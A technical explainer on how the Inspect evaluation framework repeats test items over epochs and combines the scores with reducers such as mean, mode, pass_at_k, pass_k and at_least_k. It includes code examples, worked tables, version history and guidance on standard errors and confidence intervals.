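# Epochs and score reducers in Inspect: repeated sampling, pass@k and at-least-k

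## How Inspect runs a test item several times and combines the scores

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for evaluating large language models, developed by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists Inspect under the MIT licence. An Inspect evaluation sends a set of test items to a model, scores each response and reports a few summary figures, such as the share of items the model got right. By default, Inspect runs each item once. If the user asks for more runs, each item gets several scores, and Inspect normally merges them into one before it calculates the summary figures.

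Repeating an item is worthwhile because a model's output is partly random. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same question can therefore diverge at any word. In a long task, where the model runs commands and responds to the results, a small early difference can lead to a different plan and outcome. If a second model grades the answers, its grades can vary too.

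Users can partly control how random a model's output is. The command reference, UK AISI's *inspect eval*, describes a temperature setting between 0 and 2, where a value such as 0.2 makes output more focused and 0.8 makes it more random. It also lists a random seed, but only for six model providers, including OpenAI and Google. With the settings fixed, each item has a success probability p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. A single pass or fail gives very little information about p, because an item the model solves nineteen times in twenty can produce the same result as one it solves one time in three.

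### The parts of the pipeline

The central object in Inspect is the task, which UK AISI describes as combining a dataset, one or more solvers and a scorer. The dataset holds the test items. A solver produces an attempt and can be anything from a single model call to an agent with tools.

Inspect calls one test item a *sample*. This often causes confusion, because many papers on repeated attempts use "sample" for one output of the model. The documentation is not entirely consistent either, since the table of reducers in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* defines one reducer by the number of correct "samples" when it means attempts. In this report, "sample" always means a test item.

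An *epoch* is one complete run through the samples, so n epochs give n attempts at each sample. In model training, the same word means a pass over the training data. A *scorer* judges one attempt and returns a score. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, the score object has a value and four optional fields: the answer extracted from the model's output, an explanation, a reason code for unusual outcomes, and free-form metadata. A *reducer* combines one sample's scores from several epochs into a single score. A *metric* summarises scores across samples; the usual metrics are accuracy and the standard error.

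The same reducers can also combine the scores that several scorers give to one attempt. A user does this with the function `multi_scorer()`, which UK AISI illustrates with a panel of grading models and the reducer `mode`. Once each attempt has a single combined score, Inspect combines those scores across attempts.

### One task from start to finish

Take a task with four arithmetic questions and five epochs:

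```python
Task(
    dataset=four_questions,
    solver=generate(),
    scorer=match(numeric=True),
    epochs=Epochs(5, "mode"),
)
```

With N = 4 samples and n = 5 epochs, Inspect makes 20 attempts, and the scorer gives each one a raw score of C for correct or I for incorrect. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Sample | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Reduced with `mode` | Reduced with `mean` |
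|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | C | C | 1.0 |
| 2 | C | I | C | C | I | C | 0.6 |
| 3 | I | C | I | I | C | I | 0.4 |
| 4 | I | I | C | I | I | I | 0.2 |

The reducer combines the scores in each row. `mode` keeps the most common score, so the five scores for sample 2 become a single C. The metrics are then calculated from the column of four reduced scores, one per sample, rather than from the 20 raw scores. Accuracy under `mode` is two out of four, or 0.50. Under `mean` it is the average of 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.55.

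Inspect's built-in scorers use four labels, which the default converter, `value_to_float()`, turns into numbers. CORRECT becomes 1, PARTIAL becomes 0.5, and INCORRECT and NOANSWER become 0. The function also converts numeric strings and common pairs such as "yes" and "no", and maps any other string to 0. The default reducer, `mean`, applies this conversion before the metrics are computed, and UK AISI notes that it does so even with one epoch.

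If a scorer returns "pass" and "fail", the default reducer converts every "pass" to 0, and the task reports an accuracy of zero for a model that passed everything. Giving the accuracy metric its own converter does not help, because the reducer has already replaced "pass" with 0 before the metric runs. The user has to give the same converter to the reducer, as in `Epochs(1, mean_score(value_to_float=to_float))`, where `to_float` treats "pass" as correct. The default reducer also converts both wrong answers and missing answers to 0, so a custom metric that counts NOANSWER labels after the reduction will find none.

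An attempt can also end without a verdict, for example when a grading model's reply is unreadable. Inspect stores such an attempt as NaN ("not a number"), and the built-in reducers leave it out.

### Setting the number of epochs and the reducer

The `Epochs` object in the example holds a count and a reducer. A plain integer, such as `epochs=5`, uses the default reducer, which is `mean` according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, the reference for the Python interface. The second argument to `Epochs` can also be a list. With `Epochs(5, ["at_least_2", "at_least_5"])`, Inspect runs the five epochs once and computes the metrics separately for each reducer, so the second reducer requires no further calls to the model under test. In the table above, the share of samples with at least two correct attempts is 0.75, and the share with five is 0.25.

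The command line offers three matching options: `--epochs`, which defaults to 1, `--epochs-reducer`, and `--no-epochs-reducer`, which turns reduction off. People who run an evaluation are often not the people who wrote it, so the rules for overriding a task's own settings matter. For a task that specifies `Epochs(5, "mode")`, they work like this:

| What the user adds at run time | Epochs | Reducer |
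|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | `mode` |
| `--epochs 20`, or `epochs=20` in Python | 20 | `mode` |
| `--epochs 20 --epochs-reducer mean`, or `Epochs(20, "mean")` | 20 | `mean` |
| `--epochs 20 --no-epochs-reducer` | 20 | none |

An integer changes the number of epochs but keeps the task's reducer. This is sensible for `mode` or `mean`, which have the same meaning at any count, but riskier for a reducer with a number in its name. `at_least_5` requires every attempt to succeed when there are five epochs but only a quarter of them when there are twenty, so a user who adds `--epochs 20` to get a more precise result also makes the test much easier to pass. UK AISI suggests giving the task a parameter for epochs when changing the count should also change the reducer.

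The cache settings are worth checking before a repeated run, because Inspect can store model outputs and reuse them to save money. Its cache policy has had an option to ignore epochs since June 2024, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). With that option on, later epochs could reuse the first epoch's output, and five epochs would contain only one real attempt.

### Which metrics receive reduced scores

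Most metrics should work on one score per sample, but some need every attempt. The standard example is `frequency()`, which reports how often each category of outcome occurred. In the task above, it counts 11 correct and 9 incorrect attempts out of 20. If `mode` had first reduced each row to its most common score, `frequency()` would count samples instead. Metrics therefore have a `scores` setting with three possible values.

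| Setting | What the metric receives when there are several epochs |
|---|---|
| `"auto"` (the default) | Reduced scores, or all raw scores if the user has turned reduction off |
| `"reduced"` | Reduced scores only; the task must have a reducer |
| `"unreduced"` | All raw scores, whatever the reducer |

A scorer can list both metrics that use reduced scores and metrics that use unreduced scores. With four samples and `Epochs(5, "mode")`, `accuracy()` gets the four reduced scores and `frequency()` gets all 20 unreduced scores. If the task has several reducers, Inspect runs the metrics on reduced scores once for each reducer and the metrics on unreduced scores only once.

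Under the `"auto"` setting, passing `--no-epochs-reducer` makes Inspect compute both accuracy and the standard error over all 20 attempts. Accuracy is 11 out of 20, the same 0.55 that `mean` gives, because every sample has the same number of scored attempts. The standard error changes because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one question as if they were separate questions.

A run with two reducers and two metrics produces four figures, but the log listing shows only one. By default, Inspect shows the first metric of the first score, which presumably comes from the first reducer in the list when there are several. A task's author can choose which figure to show with `headline_metric`. For example, with `Epochs(5, ["mean", "pass_at_5"])`, `HeadlineMetric(metric="accuracy", reducer="pass_at_5")` selects the accuracy under `pass_at_5`, the estimated probability that at least one of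 five attempts succeeds. The same figure appears in the progress line during the run and in the data frames that Inspect builds from its logs.

If any part of the headline declaration matches nothing in the results, Inspect logs a warning and uses the default instead, so a misspelt reducer name can make it display a different figure. UK AISI's documentation for the data frame lists headline columns for the scorer, the score, the metric, its value and its standard error, but none for the reducer. Anyone comparing headline accuracies across many logs should therefore first check the full record in each log, under `log.results.headline`.

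### What a reduced score keeps

A reduced score has the same fields as the score for a single attempt. The built-in reducers calculate a new value, fill in the answer or the explanation only if it is identical in all epochs, and take the metadata from the first epoch. Short numerical answers may match fairly often, but explanations written afresh by a grading model hardly ever will, so the explanation field will almost always be empty in that case.

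This last rule can produce wrong results without any error message. Suppose a scorer records in its metadata how many steps the model took, and the evaluation's author writes a metric to average them:

```python
@metric
def mean_steps() -> Metric:
    def compute(scores: list[SampleScore]) -> float:
        steps = [s.score.metadata["steps"] for s in scores]
        return sum(steps) / len(steps)
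    return compute
```

This works with one epoch, so the author's own tests will probably pass. With five epochs, the metric receives four reduced scores, each with the step count from the first attempt. If the model took 2 steps on a question in the first epoch and 10 in each of the other four, the metric uses 2, although the average is 8.4. The problem is worse for metrics that combine metadata with the value. For example, a metric that reports accuracy for attempts in which the model used a calculator would take the calculator flag from the first epoch and the accuracy from all five, so the result would not describe any real set of attempts.

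The simplest fix is to declare the metric with `@metric(scores="unreduced")`, so that it receives all 20 scores with their own metadata. If the metric must give one result per sample, UK AISI recommends a custom reducer that merges the fields as needed. Another option is to store the step count in the score's value instead of its metadata. A scorer can return a dictionary of numbers as its value, and the helper function `aggregate()` applies an ordinary metric to one of them.

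None of this affects the test item's own metadata in the dataset, such as a subject category, which is the same in every epoch. The function `grouped()` uses this metadata to report a metric separately for each category.

### How the feature developed

Inspect has reduced scores since its first months, but several of the parts described above are recent. The first release in the changelog dates from 21 April 2024. Version 0.3.19, released on 2 August 2024, was the first to reduce scores before computing metrics, and it averaged them by default. Version 0.3.20 added the `Epochs` object the next day. Version 0.3.21 added `pass_at_k` on 7 August, and version 0.3.22 corrected its results the same day. Version 0.3.23, released in mid-August, began recording each sample's reduced scores in the log along with the results.

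A year later, version 0.3.126 (1 September 2025) added the option to run metrics without a reducer. That October, UK AISI fixed the function for correcting scores by hand, which had been silently changing only the first epoch of a multi-epoch run. The function now requires the user to specify the epoch.

Most of the remaining changes were made in 2026. Version 0.3.221, on 16 May, fixed how the already established `at_least` and `pass_at` recorded their names. Four days later, version 0.3.224 added `pass_k`, which gives the probability that all k attempts succeed. In August, Inspect added `collect`, which keeps all the scores as a list, and `headline_metric`. Version 0.3.262, on 2 September, made a strict majority the default rule for panels of grading models. Previously, the most common grade won even without a majority. The same task file can give different figures under different releases,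 so the version number is worth checking before comparing old and new logs.

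## What each reducer computes

In the example above, the model succeeded in two of its five attempts at sample 3, with scores of I, C, I, I and C. The reducer determines whether this sample counts as a failure, a success or something in between. The table applies the definitions in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference page for scorers, metrics and reducers.

| Reducer | What it computes | Result for sample 3 |
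|---|---|---|
| `mean` | The average score | 0.4 |
| `median` | The middle score, in order of size | 0 |
| `mode` | The most common score | I |
| `majority` | The score that more than half of the epochs share; unscored if there is none | I |
| `max` | The highest score | 1 |
| `pass_at_2` | The estimated chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds | 0.7 |
| `pass_k_2` | The estimated chance that both of two attempts succeed | 0.1 |
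| `at_least_2` | 1 if two or more epochs succeeded, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| `at_least_3` | 1 if three or more epochs succeeded, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| `collect` | A list of all the scores | [I, C, I, I, C] |

`mode`, `majority` and `collect` work directly on the scorer's labels. The other reducers first convert each label to a number, so only they accept a `value_to_float` converter. `mode` is therefore easier to use with a scorer that returns "pass" and "fail", because it keeps the label "pass", which a converter on the accuracy metric can still turn into 1.

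`collect` returns all the scores as a list, without summarising them. UK AISI recommends it for panels of grading models, where a metric such as `krippendorff_alpha()` needs every grade to measure how far the graders agree. It is a poor choice for epochs unless the task has a metric that can handle lists. The `accuracy()` metric prints a warning and treats a list as 0, so a task with `Epochs(5, "collect")` would report an accuracy of zero.

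### Estimating the chance of at least one success

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a sample succeeds. If the sample's success probability p were known, pass@k would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, because all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In practice p is unknown, so `pass_at_k` estimates the result from n recorded epochs, where n can be larger than k. Inspect's formula comes from the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues that introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code.

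The formula counts groups of epochs. Five epochs form ten pairs. In sample 3, epochs 2 and 5 succeeded and epochs 1, 3 and 4 failed, so three pairs (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4) contain no success. The other seven contain at least one success, which gives 7/10 = 0.7.

For any n and k, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k epochs from n. If c epochs succeeded, n − c failed, and C(n − c, k) of the possible groups consist entirely of failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

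pass_at_k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

If there are fewer than k failures, no group can consist entirely of failures and the result is 1.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole run equals the true pass@k. If the attempts are independent and share the same p, both attempts in any pair of epochs fail with probability (1 − p)². The ten pairs overlap, but this doesn't change the expected share of pairs in which both attempts fail, which is still (1 − p)². The same argument works for groups of any size k.

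A simpler method substitutes the observed success rate c/n for p, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. For sample 3 this is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This is equivalent to drawing two epochs with replacement, so the same epoch can be drawn twice. A repeated epoch gives no second chance of success, so the result is too low on average.

If p is 0.4, the true pass@2 is 0.64. With two successes out of five, the shortcut gives exactly that, while `pass_at_2` gives 0.7. This doesn't show that the shortcut is the better estimator, because a sample with p = 0.4 can also produce other results. The next table covers all possible results, along with the corresponding estimates of the chance that both attempts succeed.

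| Successes in 5 epochs | Probability at p = 0.4 | `pass_at_2` | 1 − (1 − c/n)² | `pass_k_2` | (c/n)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.078 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.259 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average, weighted by probability** | | **0.64** | **0.59** | **0.16** | **0.21** |

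`pass_at_2` averages the correct 0.64, while the shortcut averages 0.59. For k = 2 the shortfall is p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks as the number of epochs grows. The shortfall can be much larger when k is close to n. With p = 0.1, five epochs and k = 5, the true value is 0.41 and the shortcut averages 0.30. Microsoft's *Scoring Functions*, the documentation for another set of evaluation tools, includes the shortcut only for comparison and uses the unbiased estimator for scoring.

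### Estimating the chance that every attempt succeeds

pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed, or p^k for a known p. It suits systems that people need to rely on every time. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools and talk to simulated customers. Inspect estimates it by counting the groups in which every epoch succeeded:

pass_k_k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

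In sample 3, epochs 2 and 5 are the only pair in which both succeed, so `pass_k_2` is 1/10. The estimate is unbiased by the same argument as before, with successes in place of failures. Scorio, a Python library for evaluation statistics, also defines the two quantities together, as the probability that at least one selected trial succeeds and the probability that all of them do.

The shortcut here, (c/n)^k, is too high on average. In the right-hand columns of the table above, it averages 0.21 when the true value is 0.16. This happens because it counts drawing the same successful epoch twice as two successes.

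Microsoft uses this shortcut for pass^k, so its figures are not directly comparable with Inspect's. In Microsoft's example, four out of five trials succeed, and it reports a 0.33 chance that all five succeed. Inspect's `pass_k_5` for the same trials is 0, because the only group of five epochs contains a failure. Over many samples, the shortcut overstates reliability considerably, even though 0.33 looks more reasonable than 0 for a single sample. If every sample has a 0.8 chance of success on each attempt, the true pass^5 is 0.33. Over repeated runs of five epochs, the shortcut averages 0.48, while Inspect's zeros and ones average 0.33.

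### When different reducers give the same result

Several reducers coincide when every attempt has a plain pass or fail score:

- With k = 1, `pass_at_1` and `pass_k_1` both equal c/n, which is the `mean`.
- With k = n, `pass_at_k` equals `max`. There is only one group of n epochs, and it contains a success unless every attempt failed.
- With k = n, `pass_k_k` equals `at_least_k`, since both are 1 only if every attempt succeeded.
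- With five epochs, `median`, `mode`, `majority` and `at_least_3` all give a success if three or more attempts succeeded.

Some papers define pass@k by what happened in the run rather than as an estimated probability. UK AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes it as the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in k separate attempts. With exactly k epochs, `max` and `pass_at_k` both produce this figure. With ten epochs, `max` gives pass@10, even if the user wanted pass@5.

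The last case depends on there being only two labels. Suppose seven epochs produce three correct answers, two incorrect answers and two with no answer. `mode` returns C because it is the most common label, although the model failed in four of the seven attempts. `median` returns 0 because both kinds of failure convert to 0, so four of the seven values are 0. `majority` also compares labels, but it leaves the sample unscored because no label makes up more than half of the total.

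### What changes when only the number of epochs changes

`mean`, `pass_at_k` and `pass_k_k` each estimate a quantity that doesn't depend on the number of epochs, n, provided n is at least k. More epochs only make the estimate more precise. With `max` and `at_least_k`, the expected score rises with n because every extra epoch is another chance to succeed. The table shows the average reduced score for a sample with p = 0.4.

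| Reducer | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| `pass_at_2` | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| `pass_k_2` | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| `max` | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| `at_least_2` | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| `at_least_5` | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Under `at_least_2`, the model's chance of getting credit for this sample rises from about two thirds to 95 per cent, although the model and the question are the same. As epochs increase, any sample the model can solve at all will eventually score 1. Overriding only the epoch count with `--epochs` is therefore risky for these reducers.

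Raising k in proportion to the number of epochs does not fully solve the problem. At p = 0.8, the chance of at least four successes in five epochs is 0.74, but the chance of at least eight in ten is 0.68. An `at_least_k` result therefore depends on both k and the number of epochs, and the report needs to state both, as in "at least four out of five".

The results of `median`, `mode` and `majority`, which follow the majority of attempts, also depend on n. At p = 0.4, they give a success with probability 0.32 for five epochs and 0.15 for 25. As n grows, the result settles on failure for samples with p below 0.5 and on success for those with p above it. This can be useful, for example when the production system will also take a majority vote over several answers. It is less suitable for measuring how often a single answer is right, because with enough epochs a model that succeeds 45 per cent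 of the time gets the same score as one that never succeeds.

### What counts as a success

`at_least`, `pass_at` and `pass_k` count scores as successes using a threshold set by the `value` parameter, which defaults to 1.0. UK AISI's reference is slightly inconsistent about whether a score equal to the threshold counts. It describes `at_least` as counting scores greater than or equal to the threshold, but describes the parameter `k` as the number of scores that must exceed it. Only the first reading makes sense with the default, since a correct answer converts to exactly 1.

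Partial credit converts to 0.5 and so does not count. Suppose a grading model gives partial credit in four epochs and full credit in one. The `mean` is 0.6, but `at_least_2` is 0, because only one attempt reached the threshold. For the same reason `pass_at_2` is 0.4 and `pass_k_2` is 0. A task that should accept partial answers needs a lower threshold, which the short name `at_least_2` cannot express. The author has to pass the reducer as a function:

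```python
epochs=Epochs(5, at_least(2, value=0.5))
```

With this setting all five attempts count and the reduced score is 1.

The default threshold of 1.0 also causes problems with scorers that use a continuous scale. The built-in `f1()` scorer measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under `pass_at_5`, an attempt with an F1 score of 0.95 counts as a failure, just like one with 0. If a custom scorer rates answers from 1 to 10, even the lowest rating reaches the threshold, so every sample would score 1 under `pass_at_5`.

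### Ties with an even number of epochs

With pass or fail scores, an odd number of epochs cannot produce a tie if every attempt has a score. With four epochs, ties are common. For example, when p = 0.4, the probability of two successes and two failures is 0.35. The reducers differ in how they handle ties.

- `median` gives 0.5 under the usual definition, which averages the two middle scores.
- `majority` leaves the sample unscored, because two out of four is not more than half.
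- `mode` has to pick one of the two labels. UK AISI documents the rule only for panels of grading models, where the order of the models breaks the tie. For epochs, the label that appeared first presumably wins.
- `at_least_2` gives 1 and `at_least_3` gives 0.

If `mode` breaks ties in favor of the score that came first, the scores C, I, I, C reduce to C and I, C, C, I reduce to I, even though both contain two successes. The effects of these tie-breaks roughly cancel out over a large dataset but add noise to a small one.

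How `majority` treats ties has a more systematic effect, because tied samples drop out of the accuracy calculation. For a large dataset in which every sample has p = 0.4, four epochs would give an accuracy of about 0.35 under `mode` or `median`, but about 0.27 under `majority`, which counts only the two thirds of samples that were not tied. An odd number of epochs avoids most of this effect.

### Attempts without a verdict

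Even with an odd number of epochs, some attempts may have no usable score. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* normally counts a refusal, an empty reply or an answer in the wrong format as a model failure and scores it 0, but it treats an unreadable grade as a measurement failure and leaves the attempt unscored.

Unlike the other reducers, `majority` counts unscored attempts in the total, so a missing verdict makes a majority harder to reach. Suppose a grading model had judged sample 3, and its replies for two of the three failed attempts were unreadable. That would leave two successes and one failure out of five attempts.

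| Reducer | All five attempts scored | Two failed attempts unscored |
|---|---|---|
| `mean` | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| `median` | 0 | 1 |
| `mode` | I | C |
| `majority` | I | Unscored |
| `max` | 1 | 1 |
| `pass_at_2` | 0.7 | 1 |
| `pass_k_2` | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| `at_least_2` | 1 | 1 |
| `at_least_3` | 0 | 0 |

The figure for `pass_k_2` assumes that the reducer counts only scored epochs, as `pass_at_2` does. Two unreadable grades are enough to turn a failure into a success under `median` and `mode`. If grading fails at random, such changes will raise some scores and lower others. But a grader may well fail more often on long, confused or unfinished answers, which are more likely to be wrong. Leaving them out would then make the model look better than it is.

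The summary counts in the log do not show the problem, because Inspect calculates them after the reduction. In UK AISI's example, a sample with one correct epoch and one unscored epoch has a `mean` of 1.0, and the log shows one scored sample and no unscored ones. Finding out how many verdicts are missing requires checking the individual epoch scores. `majority` makes this somewhat easier, since it records the separate votes in the reduced score's metadata under the key `panel`.

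If an error occurs during scoring, the scorer produces no score for that attempt, so even `majority` cannot include it in its total. By default, the first such error stops the run, but the task's error settings can change this.

### Too few epochs for the chosen k

Missing verdicts can also leave a sample with fewer than k scored epochs, as can running a task that specifies `pass_at_5` with only three epochs. With three scored epochs, `at_least_5` is always 0 because it requires five successes. The formula for `pass_k_5` becomes zero divided by zero, and the reference does not specify the result.

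Since Inspect version 0.3.221 (16 May 2026), `pass_at_k` leaves a sample unscored when fewer than k of its attempts have scores. Earlier versions returned 1.0, according to UK AISI. This is probably because the result is 1 whenever there are fewer than k failures. With k = 5, for example, a sample with three scored attempts could count as a certain success even if all three failed. Older logs that combine `pass_at_k` with unscored attempts therefore need checking.

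Two other corrections affect scorers that return a dictionary of values. Until version 0.3.221, the result of `max` could depend on the order of the epochs if a value was missing. Until version 0.3.241 (22 June 2026), `mean`, `median`, `pass_at` and `pass_k` applied a custom converter to the dictionary's values twice.

The current rule for `pass_at_k` is safer but can discard useful results. If a task uses `pass_at_5` with exactly five epochs, one unreadable grade removes the sample from the accuracy calculation, even if the other four attempts all succeeded. Running seven or eight epochs allows for a few missing grades without changing what `pass_at_5` estimates.

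## How many epochs to run and how to read the error bars

Missing grades are one reason to run extra epochs, but the more common reason is to make the score more precise. A score from a limited number of samples and attempts would change if someone repeated the evaluation. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. How much extra epochs narrow that interval depends on where the variation comes from.

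### Two sources of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to evaluation statistics from the AI company Anthropic, treats the samples in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The mean score then varies for two reasons: another draw could contain easier or harder samples, and the model could have better or worse luck on the same ones. With N samples and n epochs, the variance of the mean score is

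(B + W/n) / N.

B is the variance of the success probability p across samples. W is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Adding epochs shrinks only W/n, while adding samples shrinks both terms.

Miller gives an example where p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. The table uses those values.

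| Samples | Epochs | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.041 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.029 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

With 100 samples, no number of epochs brings the error below 0.029. Running one epoch on 200 samples gives the same error as running four epochs on 100, 0.035, with half as many attempts. This advantage doesn't depend on the even spread, because for any fixed number of attempts the variance rises with the number of epochs. One epoch is therefore best as long as new samples take no extra work or money to obtain.

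*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of spending a fixed budget of model calls. Making every call three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as first adding test items and then, once no more were available, varying the wording of the prompts.

### What repetition gained on a coding benchmark

Miller's example favors repetition because W is twice as large as B. Many real benchmarks contain mostly samples that a given model nearly always or nearly never solves, which makes W small. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured W and B for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem five times with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs. LeetCode's judge determined which programs passed.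 On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs.

Even unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. In Miller's example the limit is 42%.

New problems are not free, however. Someone has to write and check them, and models may already have seen the old ones in training. If a new sample costs s and one attempt costs a, the most precise result for a given budget comes from

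n = √((W/B) × (s/a)).

W/B was about 0.28 on this benchmark, so five runs would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as 88 attempts. Two runs beat one only when a new problem costs more than about seven attempts. The formula gives a lower threshold, about 3.5, because it allows fractional runs. A wrong guess about costs has little effect on the interval. If problems were ten times more expensive than assumed, staying with five runs would widen it by 1.3%, and if they were ten times cheaper, by 9%.

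Zhou and colleagues still recommend two or three runs because one run per sample can't separate B from W. A small pilot with two or three epochs gives a rough estimate of both, so the evaluator can decide whether to add epochs or samples.

These percentages come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Work on pass@k commonly uses temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, where output varies more. Repetition would be more useful at a higher temperature or with more problems of medium difficulty. The study also covers only single responses, so its figures may not apply to agents that take many steps.

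### Comparing two models

Extra epochs can help much more when you compare two models on the same samples. Similar models tend to score poorly on the same samples, so subtracting one model's score from the other's on each sample removes much of the variation in difficulty. Most of what remains is often random variation between attempts, which extra epochs reduce.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports this pattern in most of the benchmarks and model pairs it examines. One example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, two separate scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Either pairing the samples or averaging many attempts reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

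Miller makes a similar calculation for 198 samples, finding the smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. He reports that running ten epochs instead of one lowers this difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. However, he mistakenly uses 1/9 for a variance that is 1/12 under his assumptions. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repetition helps slightly more than he reports.

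Temperature may explain part of the contrast with the LeetCode results. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that random variation between attempts contributed more error than differences between samples at a temperature of 0.8, but less at 0.2. At a temperature of 0.3, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard at the 95% level, even with paired comparisons and five runs.

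UK AISI suggests checking whether Inspect's confidence intervals for two models' accuracies overlap. This check is cautious and can miss real differences because it ignores the pairing of the models' scores on the same samples. A user can calculate the paired differences from the reduced scores in the two logs.

### Two questions an error bar can answer

An error bar can describe uncertainty about the model's performance on this exact benchmark or on similar tasks in general. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain why the two differ. Enough attempts can make the uncertainty about a fixed benchmark arbitrarily small, but uncertainty about other tasks remains even if the success probability p is known exactly for every task in the benchmark.

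The fixed benchmark is the right target when its particular items matter, as with a list of known bugs that a new model version must not reintroduce. But most readers of a capability score want to know how the model would do on similar tasks.

With the default `mean` reducer, Inspect's `stderr()` metric estimates the uncertainty in the mean score as a measure of performance on similar tasks. It divides the standard deviation of the reduced scores by the square root of N. That standard deviation already reflects both differences in difficulty and the randomness that remains after averaging over epochs, so the user doesn't need to estimate B and W. The calculation assumes that the samples resemble a random draw from the tasks of interest, and extra epochs can't correct an unrepresentative selection.

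The next table compares three calculations. The first column of figures uses the earlier task, with four arithmetic questions and five epochs. The second uses a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu, with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each.

| Calculation | Four questions | 20 tasks | What the error describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the reduced scores | 0.17 | 0.073 | Similar tasks |
| All attempts pooled | 0.11 | 0.025 | Neither |
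| Luck between attempts only | 0.10 | 0.020 | This exact benchmark |

Pooling happens when a user passes `--no-epochs-reducer` and keeps the ordinary `stderr()`. In the simulation, the pooled standard error is 2.9 times too small for a claim about similar tasks. It also keeps falling towards zero with every extra epoch, even though the number of tasks stays the same.

On their real data, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set. For new problems, the correct interval is wider than the pooled one by a factor of roughly √(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ = B/(B + W) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between samples. The median ρ was 0.74, which gives a factor of about 2 for five runs (n = 5).

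None of the built-in metrics that UK AISI lists isolates the error for a fixed benchmark, but a short custom metric can calculate it:

```python
from collections import defaultdict
from math import sqrt
from statistics import variance

@metric(scores="unreduced")
def fixed_set_stderr() -> Metric:
    to_float = value_to_float()
    def compute(scores: list[SampleScore]) -> float:
        attempts = defaultdict(list)
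        for s in scores:
            attempts[s.sample_id].append(to_float(s.score.value))
        parts = [variance(a) / len(a) for a in attempts.values()]
        return sqrt(sum(parts)) / len(parts)
    return compute
```

It needs at least two scored attempts at every sample. For the four arithmetic questions it returns 0.10. Running the whole benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the overall scores is simpler but wastes information. When Wang simulated five runs of 100 samples, the variance estimate based on the five overall scores was far less stable than the one computed sample by sample, with about 500 times the variance.

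### Related samples and scores near 0 or 1

Even with reduction on, `stderr()` is too small if the samples come in related groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller allowed for such groups in Anthropic models' results, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages.

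In Inspect, `stderr(cluster="passage")` makes this correction if each sample's metadata records its passage. The same option helps when an evaluation has to run without a reducer. If the metadata contains a unique identifier for each sample, clustering on it groups the attempts correctly and should give nearly the same standard error as ordinary reduction. Clustering works poorly with only a handful of groups, because the standard error is then estimated from very few independent observations.

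The metric `ci()` reports an interval instead of a standard error. This interval can mislead when nearly every sample has the same score. If a model passes all 20 samples, the standard error is 0 and the interval runs from 1 to 1. `ci_wilson()` uses a formula designed for pass/fail data and gives 0.84 to 1 in this case, so UK AISI recommends it for scores of 0 or 1.

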